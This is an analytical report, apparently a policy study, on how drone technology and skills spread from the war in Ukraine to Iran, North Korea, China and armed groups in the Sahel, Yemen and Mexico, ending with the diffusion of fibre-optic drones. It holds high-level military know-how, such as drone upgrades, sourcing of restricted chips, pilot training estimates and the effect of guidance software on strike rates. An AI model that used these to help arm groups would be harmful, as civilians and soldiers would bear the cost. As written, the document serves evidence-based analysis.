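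Mobile-phone modems took longer to adopt. In November 2023 a Geran drone appeared with one in a 3D-printed box taped to its tail, probably so that operators could tell where Ukrainian defences had brought it down, but the modem became standard only in early 2025. Engineers also tried a Starlink satellite terminal in 2024 but did not adopt it. From summer 2025 they added radio modems that pass signals from one drone to the next, which let an operator in Russia watch live video and redirect a drone in flight.

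CSIS says this iteration cycle takes weeks, but the dated examples suggest two or three months for a new antenna, eight months for a repair that needed a new design, and more than a year for the modem. CSIS also cites a Geran that Ukraine shot down a week after workers had fitted its satellite receiver, but that week covers delivery, not redesign. Russia still updates this drone much faster than ordinary weapons programmes make changes, which can take years to approve.

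Until 2026, all these changes were made to the original Iranian airframe. Russia replaced it because the structure could not bear the strain of a jet engine. TWZ's *Russia’s new Geran-5 long range kamikaze drone could be air launched* (2026) dates the first use of one jet-powered successor, the Geran-5, to the beginning of 2026. It can reach 600 kilometres an hour, compared with about 185 for the early Gerans.

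### From Russia back to Iran

In early March 2026 a Shahed drone hit the British air force base at Akrotiri in Cyprus. According to Cyprus Mail's *Drone which hit Cyprus contained Russian technology* (2026), the wreck contained a Kometa-B, a Russian navigation unit that Ukraine had first found in Russian drones the previous December. Britain sent the parts to a laboratory. RBC-Ukraine's *Iran may have used weapons with US components* (2026) reports that Vladyslav Vlasiuk, Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, confirmed that the debris contained Kometa antennas.

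This is the best evidence that a change made in the Ukraine war has travelled back to the country that designed the drone, and it gives a rough lag of three months. The true lag could be longer, since Russia may have used the unit before Ukraine found one. Ukrinform's *Russian components found in drone attacking RAF base in Cyprus* says that the drone reportedly took off from Lebanon, where Iran's ally Hezbollah is based, so more than one party may have handled the part.

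Launch crews can keep their training and tactics when a navigation unit is replaced, so adoption-capacity theory would predict that such a part spreads quickly. The find therefore shows acquisition, but it does not show that Iranian engineers could design the next version when a new jammer defeats this one.

Other claims come from officials, many of them unnamed. Gulf Times' *US intel probe 'Russia role in Iran strikes on CIA facilities'* (2026), a Reuters report, cites a source who said Russia had supplied a related unit, the Kometa-M, to make Iran's Shaheds more accurate. The Kremlin had dismissed an earlier report of this as "fake news". American officials have acknowledged that Russia helped Iran with targeting in the Gulf, but they had reached no firm conclusion on whether it helped with strikes on CIA facilities there. Some sources warned that Iran could have aimed at the American embassy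 in Riyadh and hit the CIA's office inside it by chance.

The evidence that Iran has received complete Russian drones is thinner. Bondar cites reports that Iran used Gerans assembled in Izhevsk against the United Arab Emirates. Kyiv Post describes a Russian-marked Geran-2 found near a port in Dubai, but the report came from a Telegram channel for Russians living in the Emirates, and the newspaper could not verify it. If the markings are real, an investigator with the wreck could probably tell which factory built the drone, because the factories use different series letters and parts.

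Western security officials and a person close to the Kremlin told the Financial Times that Iran also asked Russia this year for newer, more advanced Gerans, according to Ynet's *Iran seeks Russia’s jet-powered upgrade of its Shahed drones* (2026). The request is fairly credible because one source was on the Russian side, but the report does not describe a delivery. To supply Iran, Russia would have to give up some of the drones it launches at Ukraine.

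Delivering the Geran-5 to Iran would matter for the spread of autonomy, because the drone carries thermal cameras and software that recognises targets. The Kometa units found or reported so far only help a drone follow a preset route. Iran would probably still need to retrain the Geran-5's software for the Gulf, or ask Russia to do it.

### North Korean workers and soldiers

North Korea sends people to Russia, and they can take home any skills they gain. Estimates of how many work on drones vary widely. The Korea Times' *N. Korea could bolster drone capabilities through workers at Russian factory* (2026) cites a Ukrainian intelligence estimate of up to 12,000 at Alabuga. The Insider's *Russia employs thousands of North Koreans to build combat drones* (2026) reports that the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team estimates up to 25,000 across the Russian drone industry. The team consists of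 the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries, according to Meduza's *Up to 25,000 North Koreans may be making military drones in Russia* (2026).

The larger number is probably near the maximum. Russia hosted between 15,000 and 30,000 North Korean workers of all kinds at the end of 2025, so unless many more have arrived this year, 25,000 in drone factories would leave few for building sites and other jobs. Both estimates come from governments hostile to Russia or North Korea.

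*Petty theft case exposes North Korean worker at key Russian drone facility* (Sokolin, 2026) reports that a court in Tatarstan convicted a North Korean of stealing a credit card and buying $133 worth of goods with it. The case incidentally revealed that he worked at the drone plant. This proves the presence of only one worker, but it comes from a Russian court, which had no reason to support Ukraine's claims.

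Pyongyang's immediate gain is money. The sanctions monitors estimate that North Koreans working abroad earned their government as much as $800 million in a year. h.ua's *Близько 25 тисяч громадян КНДР працюють на російських дронових підприємствах* (2026) reports that about 25,000 of them work in Russian drone factories, at an average wage of about $7,500 a year. Together they would earn less than $190 million, although the article attributes the whole sum to them.

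North Korea's gain in skill is an inference. CSIS and the Bush Institute argue that its workers could bring home production expertise that would threaten South Korea, Japan and American forces in the region. After a year on an assembly line, a worker will know how to lay up a wing or wire a harness, and perhaps how to organise the work so that thousands of inexperienced people can do it. North Korea could use that knowledge because it has plenty of labour. But assembly workers rarely see why engineers changed an antenna, and a country needs that reasoning to run its own feedback loop. The Insider's *Up to 12,000 North Koreans work under conditions of forced labor* (2026) reports that Russian teenagers and workers from poorer countries assemble the same drones. Simple tasks make it easier to use such a workforce but teach each worker less.

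Soldiers may carry home more useful lessons. A deputy head of Ukrainian military intelligence, cited by h.ua, counted 8,500 North Korean troops in Russia in August 2026, including 400 drone operators. Zelensky has also said that Russia plans to bring in 30,000 to 50,000 North Koreans to learn from the war, but a claim about an enemy's plans is weaker evidence than a count of troops already there.

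Four hundred operators would make little difference as a fighting force, but they could matter as teachers. If a quarter of them went home to North Korea and each taught 50 pilots a year, the country would gain 5,000 pilots annually who had learned from someone with combat experience. The German army spread its assault tactics this way in the First World War. North Korea would still have no source of new lessons once the fighting ended.

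### China as supplier and student

China does not admit to taking part in the war, but its products appear in almost every part of the Geran. CSIS found Chinese engines, antennas, radio modems and cameras in different versions. Vesti.az reports that the jet-powered models use a Chinese turbojet, and that after Ukraine published this, mentions of the engines disappeared from the manufacturer's English website but stayed on its Chinese pages.

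China's share of the parts in Russian drones depends on what one counts. A commonly quoted estimate is that China supplies about 80 per cent of the critical electronics. Bondar found a much smaller share for the parts that make onboard AI possible. Using a Ukrainian military intelligence database, she identified 705 such parts in recovered Russian drones (465 processors, 122 memory units and 118 sensors). Companies headquartered in the United States made more than half of them. Chinese companies made less than 9 per cent, although they made about 16 per cent of the sensors.

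Both figures could be right. Bondar excluded motors, batteries, radios and airframes, where Chinese manufacturers are strongest, and assigned each part to the country of its maker's headquarters, even if it was made in China. Her data also come from components that Ukraine recovered and recorded, which may over-represent larger drones and miss cheap FPVs. She still finds that Western chips reach Russia mainly through China. China therefore manufactures many of the parts in Russian drones, but its contribution to their autonomy is mostly as a route for processors.

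Selling parts also lets Chinese firms learn some of what combat teaches. The new antenna layout that reached the Geran in January 2025 came from China, as did the sixteen-element versions of March and June. The timing suggests that Russian customers were telling Chinese manufacturers what Ukrainian jammers could do, and that the manufacturers were redesigning in response. This is an inference from dates, but a strong one, because few civilian customers need protection against so much jamming. If it is right, the manufacturers' engineers would know more about resisting modern electronic warfare than those of most countries at peace.

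Evidence that China's armed forces are learning at the same speed is less direct. China displayed the Feilong-300D, a copy of the Shahed, at an air show in 2024, which shows that Chinese designers studied the drone but not that units have trained with it. Russian and Chinese officials said in February 2024 that they had discussed doctrine for the military use of AI, but this shows only interest. The Russian state company Rostec has sent engineering students to China for internships on AI in engine design and robotics, but these bring knowledge to Russia.

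China has strong reasons to train its forces on the war's lessons, especially in defending bases and ships against cheap drones, and it can watch much of the fighting in public video. Without buying anything from Russia, Chinese units could practise against jamming as dense as that in Ukraine, or replace their drones several times a year. Either would be better evidence that China had learned from the war than a new drone model at an air show. Politics also limits cooperation, because Beijing has repeatedly called for international limits on fully autonomous weapons, while Moscow wants minimal restrictions.

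### How well controls on parts have held

The United States and its allies restrict exports to Russia mainly through licences. A company needs its government's permission to sell listed electronics there, and the government will usually refuse. American rules also cover many goods made abroad with American technology. Governments can sanction foreign companies that supply Russia anyway, as Washington has done with some Indian firms. The strictest rules on AI processors apply to the powerful chips that train large models in data centres.

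Drones use much weaker chips, in compact modules that civilian companies buy for robots and cameras. Investigators have found Nvidia's Jetson Orin in a Shahed-136 and in the V2U, a Russian attack drone. Bondar judges that the V2U is probably fully autonomous, because the recovered drones had enough computing power to choose targets and no equipment for an operator to control them. The controls did not prevent Russia from getting this capability.

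Trade records show that export controls have partly worked. Direct exports from Western countries to Russia fell sharply after 2022, while shipments from China and Hong Kong rose. According to reports in 2024, India had become Russia's second-largest supplier of restricted technology after China, and its deliveries included servers containing $300 million of Nvidia chips. The sales were legal in India because it has not joined the sanctions. Controls therefore bind companies only in the countries that enforce them, and those countries can only threaten companies elsewhere with the loss of American business.

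UNITED24 Media's *Unboxing Russia’s Geran-4 Drone* also found that nearly all the electronics in this 2026 model were foreign. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Novel Russian jet-powered drones rely on Chinese, Taiwanese, U.S. components* (2026) reports that Ukraine records the serial number of every component it recovers. Those numbers can help manufacturers find out when they made a part and who first bought it, which matters because Russia could still be using parts it bought before the restrictions.

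Wreckage cannot show how many drones Russia failed to build, or how much more it paid for each chip. The Izhevsk factory replaced several foreign parts with Russian ones and used engines from two Chinese sources, which suggests that supply worries affected the design. But the Geran became faster and harder to jam during the same years, so any shortage was not severe enough to stop its development.

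Export controls may have done more to limit the training of large models. Russia's national AI strategy, updated in 2024, acknowledges limited access to advanced computing and aims for one exaflop of capacity by 2030, up from 0.073. Russian developers mostly adapt openly released foreign models, including Meta's Llama and China's Qwen and DeepSeek. The departure of many technical specialists also held Russia back, so export controls are only part of the explanation. Small guidance software needs little computing power anyway.

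### Which partners can improve a drone on their own

Iran has the best record after Russia. It designed the Shahed, and its own jet-powered version appeared over Ukraine in January 2024, about a year before Ukrainian intelligence reported that Russia was setting up a production line for one. That shows Iran can produce new models, but not that it can change a model every few months in response to losses. Iran's request for Gerans suggests it has fallen behind in making such changes, though a country under attack may simply want more drones from any source.

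Since March 2026 Iran has also had combat results of its own. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* describes how it kept up large drone attacks on the Gulf states after American and Israeli strikes killed its supreme leader and several commanders. This took considerable organisation, but Iran could launch many drones without improving them. The wrecks in the Gulf could show whether it has a working feedback loop. Iranian-made changes within a few months of a new American or Gulf defence would mean Iran was learning from its own fighting, while changes that kept arriving as Russian parts would mean it still depended on Russia's war for improvements.

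Chinese companies have shown that they can redesign components in two or three months for a customer at war, and China has the factories to mass-produce them. It is uncertain whether China's army could direct that capacity, because the companies have been responding to Russian units, and Chinese commanders would have to learn to report failures and change orders as quickly as those units do. North Korea has shown the least ability to improve weapons on its own. It has people in the factories and at the front, but the known evidence is of their work on Russian drones. A first sign of independent progress would be a change to the design of a North Korean drone after its operators returned from the war.

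## How armed groups acquire drone capability

Unlike Russia's state partners, most armed groups lack factories and armies. They get drones and the skill to use them in four ways. A state patron can train or equip them, people with combat experience can join or teach them, their members can copy what they see online, and they can buy drones commercially. Most groups use more than one.

| Group | State patron | Experienced people | Online material | Commercial market |
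|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), Mali | Ukrainian trainers, though Kyiv denies helping | About 15 Ukrainian specialists, by their own account | Probable | Likely source of its drones |
| JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel | None known | An FLA officer who changed sides | Probable | Likely source of its drones |
| Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) | None known | 13 trainers from the Middle East | Probable | Reported purchase of 35 drones |
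| Houthis, Yemen | Iran | Now teach other groups | Little evidence | Some adapted commercial drones |
| Mexican cartels | None known | Alleged training in Ukraine | Probable | In use since the early 2010s |

### Training from a state patron

The best-documented transfer of drone skills from the war in Ukraine to an armed group involves the FLA, a Tuareg-led separatist movement fighting the Malian army and its Russian paramilitary allies. The group's spokesman told Reuters that Ukrainians had trained its members to use drones in a 30-day course outside Mali in 2023, as Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues (2026) report in *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones*. About ten months later, in July 2024, the FLA's drone team first used one-way attack drones, at the battle of Tinzaouaten on the Algerian border.

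Other accounts support the claim. Jamestown Foundation's *Ukraine Targets Russian Forces in Sahel* summarises an October 2024 Le Monde investigation, in which a source close to Ukrainian intelligence said that some Tuareg fighters had trained in Ukraine and that several Ukrainian specialists had taught rebels in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. eNCA's *From Donbas to the desert* mentions inflatable decoy vehicles among the tactics the rebels took from Ukrainian intelligence. In September 2026, CNN's *Ukraine is fighting Russia anywhere it can* (Kottasová, 2026) found about 15 Ukrainian drone specialists working in northern Mali.

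Accounts differ on what these specialists do. Two Ukrainians told CNN that the team trains fighters and helps to run operations, whereas the FLA denies that Ukrainians have taken a direct part. Ukraine's foreign ministry has rejected all accusations that it supports armed groups in the Sahel, most recently on 2 November. Mali and Russia have an interest in blaming their defeats on Ukraine. The training is fairly well established, because people on both sides of it have described it, but it is less clear who in Ukraine ordered it.

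The FLA improved quickly after the course. *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel* (Lyammouri and Milnes, 2026), a study for a Moroccan think tank, analysed 245 drone incidents in seven West and Central African countries between September 2023 and early July 2026. It found that the FLA started about ten months after JNIM but advanced faster. Within a year of its first attack, the FLA was using FPVs that could threaten armoured vehicles. It acquired fibre-optic drones in July 2025, and in March 2026 it launched about 25 drones in a single attack on a military camp at Gao airport. The study ranks the FLA among the most advanced non-state drone users in the world.

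The attacks have done less damage than this progress might suggest. Satellite images taken the day after the Gao attack showed no major damage, and a Russian air-defence system reportedly shot down 12 of the drones. In April the FLA and JNIM jointly captured the northern town of Kidal, but the FLA's published footage of the battle shows only four drone strikes. The analyst Sergey Eledinov argues in allAfrica's *Mali* (2026) that fifteen specialists cannot raise the fighters' general level of training or change the character of the war. He is probably right about the war as a whole, but fifteen teachers could make a large difference to a drone team of a few dozen people.

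Iran's long-running support for the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, has helped them become proficient enough to teach others. *African Non-State Actors Put Drones on the Attack* (Dass, 2025) reports that they passed drone skills to al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen, which has used armed drones since 2023. The Houthis did this despite ideological differences, as Hezbollah did when it trained al-Qaeda in the 1990s.

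The Houthis' links with Somalia have spread less drone capability. The UN reported that al-Shabaab, al-Qaeda's Somali affiliate, sent several hundred fighters to Yemen for training. *Drone Terror Rising* (Solano, 2026) reports that in 2024 authorities in Puntland, a region of Somalia, intercepted five armed drones sent from Yemen. Al-Shabaab had not carried out an armed drone attack by October 2025. The lost shipment may be one reason, or the group may have preferred other weapons. Several groups that dealt with Hezbollah likewise never adopted suicide bombing.

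### Fighters who bring skill with them

Many governments worry that foreign volunteers will learn to fly drones in Ukraine and use the skill for armed groups at home. The best-known allegation, that cartel members joined Ukraine's International Legion, is plausible but unconfirmed. Defense News reported it on 30 July 2025, relying on earlier reporting by the newsletter Intelligence Online.

Later accounts add little independent evidence. In September 2026, GNET's *From Kyiv to Culiacán* referred to "growing evidence" that Mexican cartels were learning from Ukraine. But the item it links to for this has the same headline as the Defense News article, and GNET writes only that cartel members "may" be seeking combat experience. Even if the allegation is true, it does not establish how many men trained, how many went home, or whether any have since flown drones for a cartel.

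The cartels' attacks were increasing long before these reports. They carried out 5 drone attacks in Mexico in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. Kempkey and colleagues take these figures from a June 2025 study by Henry Ziemer for CSIS. Attacks more than doubled in 2022, and if the second half of 2023 was like the first, they more than doubled again that year, to about 520. The steepest proportional rise, in 2021, came before Russia's full-scale invasion. Cartels were already modifying commercial drones for smuggling in the early 2010s. The figures end too early to show whether anyone trained in Ukraine later made a difference.

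Kempkey and colleagues cite the political scientist Thomas Hegghammer, who found that at most one in nine Western jihadists who fought abroad in earlier wars later joined a terrorist plot at home. Plots that included these veterans were more likely to kill people than plots without them. His figure doesn't measure the spread of drone skills, but one returning instructor could teach many people who never left home.

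The evidence that people carry skills between armed groups is stronger. According to a July 2025 UN report, 13 Islamic State trainers travelled from the Middle East to the Lake Chad region in late 2024 to help with acquiring and using drones. ISWAP, the Islamic State's branch there, carried out its first armed drone attacks that December. The trainers appear to have improved an existing effort, because Dass dates ISWAP's reconnaissance flights to 2020 and its experiments with armed drones to 2022 or 2023. The trainers' experience probably came from Iraq and Syria, where the Islamic State flew drones in the mid-2010s, so it may owe little to the war in Ukraine.

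ISWAP evidently uses drones in only a minority of its attacks. The conflict monitor ACLED counts 15 ISWAP drone attacks since 2024, while Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* reports 92 ISWAP attacks of all kinds in 2025 alone, up from 20 the year before. The two counts use different data, so the comparison is approximate.

JNIM's case is harder to trace. Dass reports that an officer linked to the FLA's drone operations joined JNIM in mid-2024 and probably strengthened its drone work. Noude (2026), in *AES : comment les djihadistes ont appris à frapper avec des drones*, cites ACLED figures that show JNIM carried out fewer than ten armed drone strikes in 2024 and about 80 in 2025. The increase fits Dass's account, but the officer's arrival probably doesn't explain all of it.

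Ukrainian training cannot explain how JNIM began using drones. Its first recorded drone attack was in September 2023, at about the time of the FLA's course. It dropped two bombs on a rival militia, and neither exploded. Noude notes that no source directly links JNIM to training in Ukraine, and Corey-Boulet and colleagues could not establish whether JNIM benefited from the FLA's training. But the two groups now fight together, so their members can learn from one another. Lyammouri and Milnes estimate that the time one Sahelian group takes to match another's new drone capability has fallen to as little as two months.

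### Copying from online footage

Both armies in Ukraine publish large amounts of combat video online. GNET describes online communities that share this footage along with tactical analysis and technical advice, and argues that Mexican cartels are learning from them. Don Rassler of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, calls the war "a key learning laboratory" for groups around the world.

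Copying tactics from videos is probably the most widely used channel and certainly the hardest to measure. Watching a video leaves no wreckage, shipment or witness, so analysts usually infer copying from similar tactics. That inference is weak when the group has other sources of training. Dass sees the FLA's fibre-optic drones as a sign that it is learning from other wars, but they could also result from the direct Ukrainian help he reports. Hezbollah is a better example of indirect learning. It released its first footage of a fibre-optic strike in March 2026, and an analyst quoted in C4ISRNET's *Frustrating Israel, fiber-optic killer drone technology has arrived in southern Lebanon* (2026) says its members are teaching themselves to use FPVs.

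Online footage shows what drones can do, which can persuade a commander to set up a drone team, but it is much less useful for teaching someone to fly. Published videos show mostly successes, so viewers may not realise that pilots of small drones in Ukraine usually miss. The FLA and JNIM now publish their own attack videos, which spread the idea of using drones further.

### Buying on the commercial market

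The commercial market supplies most of the aircraft. Experts told Reuters that Sahelian groups buy ordinary commercial models, smuggle them in and adapt them for combat. The finished weapon costs a few hundred dollars. Corey-Boulet and colleagues could not determine where the groups bought their drones. *Nigerian Terrorists Increase COTS Armed Drone Use* (2026), an article in the US Africa Command's magazine ADF, cites a Nigerian newspaper report that ISWAP had acquired 35 drones.

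Dass counts at least nine African countries where armed groups have drones. *Lessons from Africa's Drone Wars* (Allen 2026), an October study for the Africa Center for Strategic Studies, argues that easier access to drones has given non-state actors an advantage and that governments will need several layers of defence. The argument is persuasive on cost, since a cheap drone can threaten an aircraft or fuel depot worth millions. But governments can buy the same small drones in larger numbers, and Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger have also bought armed Turkish ones. The groups' advantage depends partly on their opponents' weak defences. Lyammouri and Milnes found that defenders used counter-drone systems in only ten of the 245 incidents.

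The groups have access to the same market but are not equally capable. ISS Africa's *Drones as weapons* suggests that outside support, control of territory and members' technical knowledge influence which drones a group acquires. Consistent with this, ACLED counts 187 JNIM drone attacks up to mid-November 2026 and 48 by the FLA and its predecessors, but the FLA's are more sophisticated. Direct teaching appears to have affected the quality of attacks more than their number.

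Differences in their targets complicate the comparison between the FLA and JNIM. The FLA often fights Russian convoys and fortified bases, so it has more reason to develop advanced methods. JNIM also attacks lightly defended militia posts, where simpler methods are enough. Lyammouri and Milnes found that JNIM had shown no new drone capability for more than a year and increasingly dropped bombs from reusable drones. Analysts who spoke to Reuters later in the year thought JNIM had increased its one-way drone attacks in 2026. Both could be true if JNIM was making more frequent use of a method it already knew.

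### Skill has spread, but AI has not

Kempkey and colleagues reported in August 2026 that conflict zones have so far passed on human skill and not AI. Armed groups can get AI elsewhere, since anyone can download it or use it through a commercial service. Kempkey and colleagues argue that war zones add tacit knowledge, such as how to use a technology under fire, fit it into existing tactics and deal with an enemy's defences. In the cases they examined, that knowledge was about how to fly drones. They found no group that combined AI-assisted design with people who had learned their skills in combat.

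The evidence since then has not overturned this conclusion, although four claims might appear to contradict it.

In the FLA's attack at Gao in March 2026, 18 pilots flew 25 drones, according to Lyammouri and Milnes. The attack is often called a drone swarm, but they use the term only to mean a large coordinated launch, not drones that coordinate themselves. Software that coordinated the drones would not have needed nearly one pilot per drone. The attack is therefore good evidence that piloting skill has spread, but no evidence that AI has.

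Descriptions of the FLA's videos are more ambiguous. Corey-Boulet and colleagues write that one drone "locks on" to a Russian vehicle, and Lyammouri and Milnes describe operators adjusting "the lock" after a first hit. These phrases could refer to tracking software or to a pilot's aim. Some consumer drones have followed moving people for years, so even a software lock would not show that anyone in Mali could train or adapt a model. The group might have bought a product with this function. The descriptions are weak evidence, but the footage deserves closer examination.

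A third claim is that terrorist groups increasingly use "AI-powered autonomous drones" that work without an operator. This would be a major development if true, but it is the weakest of the four pieces of evidence. The claim appears above Solano's article in a list of key points that the website labels as AI-generated, with no mention of a specific group, attack or recovered drone.

The Vision of Humanity article claims that terrorist groups use advanced AI models to plan attacks, which is plausible because general-purpose chatbots are widely available. But planning an attack with a chatbot is different from putting guidance software on a weapon, and it does not require a group to learn anything from a war. Such use shows that AI reaches armed groups through ordinary commercial services, which is consistent with Kempkey and colleagues' finding about conflict zones.

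The lack of confirmed cases of armed groups using drones with onboard guidance computers is only moderately reassuring. Ukrainian investigators discovered the computers in Russia's Molniya drones by examining wrecks, and investigators probably examine far fewer wrecks in Mali or Nigeria. An armed group could use a cheap guidance module for some time before anyone proved it. The strongest evidence would be a recovered drone with a guidance computer and software on board, from a group that had used it in combat.

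Armed groups are most likely to get AI-guided weapons from a state patron. Kempkey and colleagues cite analysts who warn that Iran could copy captured American drones and pass improvements to the Houthis and Hezbollah. Iran has also asked Russia for newer Geran drones, some of which carry target-recognition software. If Iran obtained them and supplied its allies, those groups could have AI-guided weapons without knowing how to build or update the software.

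### What cheap hardware leaves unsolved

Adoption-capacity theory, in which the spread of a military technology depends on how much money and organisational change it requires, explains part of this pattern. Money is a minor obstacle, because even a small group can afford a few commercial drones. The remaining obstacles are training, supply and secrecy, and only some of these are matters of organisational change.

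Drone strikes take extensive training. Lyammouri and Milnes estimated the preparation behind particular attacks using Ukrainian training data, adjusted for conditions in the Sahel. For the Gao attack, they estimated about 8,600 hours of training and 180 practice drones, with roughly 54 people supporting the 18 pilots. That is nearly 480 hours per pilot, or 12 weeks of full-time work. At $300 to $400 each, the practice drones would have cost $54,000 to $72,000.

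These are modelled estimates, and nobody outside the FLA knows how its pilots trained. The estimated 12 weeks of training match the three months that Ukrainian soldiers consider necessary for a new FPV pilot, but this is a weak check because the model starts from Ukrainian data. If the estimates are roughly right, money was a much smaller obstacle than finding about 70 people and keeping them together. The FLA had an organisational advantage as the only armed group in the region with a publicly acknowledged drone unit.

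The supply of drones is probably the tightest limit on these groups. Milnes told a conference in Morocco that heat, sand and battery failures make each lost drone hard to replace, according to Le Point's *Conflits au Sahel* (2026). JNIM and the FLA together carried out 235 recorded drone attacks in a little over three years, or about six a month. Ukraine's forces were using more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, a far larger number even if each attack in the Sahel involved several drones. Lyammouri and Milnes conclude that a shortage of drones, more than a lack of skill, is likely what prevents these groups from doing greater damage, and that removing this limit would take industrial production or a state sponsor. Ukraine's help to the FLA seems to have eased the shortage of skill much more than the shortage of drones.

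The need for secrecy makes it even harder for armed groups to train pilots and obtain equipment. A national army can train thousands of pilots openly and sign long contracts with manufacturers, whereas an armed group risks an air strike whenever it gathers its people and loses equipment when police intercept a shipment. Controlling territory helps, and Dass argues that JNIM, the FLA, ISWAP and al-Shabaab have all used safe areas to experiment, but al-Shabaab's slow progress shows that territory alone is not enough.

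The groups also face much less pressure to adapt than the armies in Ukraine, because defenders rarely jam or shoot down their drones. This may explain why JNIM stopped improving its drones while its attacks became more frequent. Better defences would reduce the damage from its current drones but also give it a reason to improve them.

### What guidance software would change

Terminal guidance would probably reduce the piloting skill armed groups need, as it has for ordinary pilots in Ukraine. A group with this software could replace lost pilots sooner and would need fewer practice flights. It would still need people to find targets, handle explosives and plan attacks, so much of the preparation behind an operation like the one at Gao would remain.

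The larger effect could be to make a group's supply of drones go further. At the success rates that average pilots achieve in Ukraine, perhaps 50 to 75 of a group's 100 drones could reach their targets with guidance, compared with about 15 without it. The gain would be smaller in the Sahel, because much of the benefit in Ukraine comes from overcoming jamming, which most Sahelian bases lack. Even doubling the number that arrive would matter to a group that struggles to replace its drones.

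Automatic target recognition would add a new barrier, because a model trained on images of Ukrainian fields and Russian armour may perform badly in a desert where soldiers and civilians drive similar pickup trucks. Retraining it would require engineers, local images and people to label them. JNIM and the FLA have begun to accumulate footage, but a few hundred attacks provide very little training data compared with the tens of thousands of flights used to build Ukraine's Avengers dataset.

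A group could avoid some of this work by accepting more mistakes. An army usually wants its software to distinguish a tank from a bus, while a group willing to kill civilians may care less. That would make crude autonomous weapons easier to adopt for the groups likely to use them most indiscriminately. But every mistaken attack would waste a scarce drone, and groups that depend on local people for recruits and shelter could lose their support.

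## How much of the spread the war caused

Drone attacks by armed groups multiplied after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but the timing alone does not prove that the war caused the increase. The Sahelian group JNIM began its drone attacks in 2023 without any known Ukrainian contact, and Mexican cartels were already increasing their use of drones before the invasion. The war's effect on a group is how much sooner the group fielded a weapon than it would have without the war, and that effect could be zero. Nobody can observe it directly, so the evidence has to come from when weapons appeared and what they looked like.

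### Four rival explanations

Each explanation implies a different schedule, which makes it possible to check them against the dates.

| Explanation | What it implies about timing | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap commercial drones | Attacks start wherever good camera drones are on sale, some before 2022, and grow steadily | Methods that appear abroad soon after they appear in Ukraine |
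| Chinese and Turkish exports | Armed drones reach governments first, in step with sales | Small attack drones in the hands of rebels |
| Civilian progress in computer vision | Guided drones appear in many countries at about the same time, with or without contact | Any improvement that needs no AI |
| Armed groups' own experience | Groups with the longest drone programmes adopt each new method first | Newcomers that overtake veterans |

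The commercial explanation fits bomb-dropping drones well. The American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL traces the tactic to Islamic State propaganda videos of early 2017, and fighters in Ukraine adopted it later. Lawfare reports that JNIM still relies heavily on converted Mavic and Matrice drones from the Chinese company DJI. Even the FLA, the Malian group that Ukrainians trained, brought down an army helicopter in February 2025 with a Chinese surveillance drone that anyone could have armed.

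Exports explain the spread of larger drones. Kurtz, Lacher and Tull, writing for the German research institute SWP, date the rapid spread of large combat drones in African wars to 2019, three years before the invasion, and name the United Arab Emirates, Turkey and Iran as the main suppliers. Exports may also have pushed rebels towards small drones. Turkish aircraft helped the Malian army take the town of Kidal in 2023, which gave the FLA a reason to seek drones that was separate from the war.

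Hezbollah is the best example of earlier drone experience. *The threat Israel didn't foresee*, a 2024 Associated Press report carried by ABC News, describes a drone programme that grew after the 2006 war with Israel, gained practice in Syria and received substantial Iranian help. In 2022 the group sent three drones over an Israeli gas facility.

Civilian computer vision is the hardest rival to test, because consumer drones already had tracking software before the invasion.

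These explanations can all be partly right. A group might buy a commercial drone, arm it with skills from an earlier war and then copy a method from Ukraine. Tracing a feature that the other four explanations do not predict helps isolate the war's contribution.

### Fibre-optic drones in Ukraine and Mali

The fibre-optic drone comes closest to such a feature. It needs no AI, exporters of large aircraft don't sell it as a standard product, and hobbyists have little use for a drone that trails a ten-kilometre cable. Some anti-tank missiles have long used wires or optical fibre for guidance, but the mass use of fibre on cheap quadcopters began in this war.

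Russian soldiers pioneered the weapon in 2024, according to RFE/RL. DroneXL (2026) dates the first Ukrainian version to December 2024, and DW, the German broadcaster, describes massive use by both sides since 2024. The lags below are counted from the spring of 2024, when the first of these drones appeared. Counting from Ukraine's first version would shorten each lag by about eight months.

The first well-documented use of fibre-optic drones outside the war in Ukraine was in northern Mali. The FLA attacked Russian and Malian forces with them on 22 June 2025, according to Feedbagel's *How Fiber-Optic Drone Warfare Spread from Ukraine to Africa's Conflicts*, a summary of a longer article. This was "a little over a year" (roughly 14 months) after the drones first appeared in Ukraine. Lyammouri and Milnes date the FLA's fibre-optic drones to July, when the group published images of one, so the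 two dates probably refer to the same arrival. ADF (2026) calls the FLA the first non-state group in the Sahel to adopt the technology.

The known Ukrainian course cannot have taught the FLA to use fibre-optic drones, because it took place in 2023, before such drones existed. The group must have learned about them later, from Ukrainian specialists, from video or from whoever sold it the parts. Goxho (2026), in a policy brief for Belgium's Egmont Institute, writes that Ukrainian specialists are training FLA fighters with fibre-optic drones, but this describes the spring of 2026 and does not explain the first attack.

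Africa Corps, the Russian paramilitary force that supports the Malian junta, began to attack with FPVs only in 2026, according to ADF, after the rebels had used them to help drive it out of several positions. It was slower than the rebels even though Russia introduced the fibre-optic drone and some Africa Corps troops had presumably fought in Ukraine. A link to the war evidently does little to speed adoption when commanders see no urgent need or the best crews and drones stay at the main front.

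### Hezbollah's fibre-optic drones

Hezbollah and Israel agreed a ceasefire in November 2024, and Hezbollah resumed the war on 2 March 2026, days after the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Long War Journal's *Israeli forces face challenges as Hezbollah ramps up use of FPV drones* (2026) reports that on 26 March Hezbollah released its first footage of what appeared to be FPV attacks, on an armoured carrier and a tank. On 13 April a man in the Israeli town of Kiryat Shmona photographed a fibre-optic drone in his garden, tangled in its own cable, for Associated Press' *Hezbollah adopts a new weapon* (2026).

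The lag from Ukraine was therefore nearly two years, but it overstates how long Hezbollah took to acquire the weapon. The group's newspaper, Al Ahed, says that it converted its attack drones to fibre during the 15-month ceasefire, when it had no occasion to show them. If that is true, Hezbollah converted them between about eight months and two years after the first fibre-optic drones flew in Ukraine. The first footage appeared soon after fighting resumed, which also suggests that the drones were ready and that crews had trained on them.

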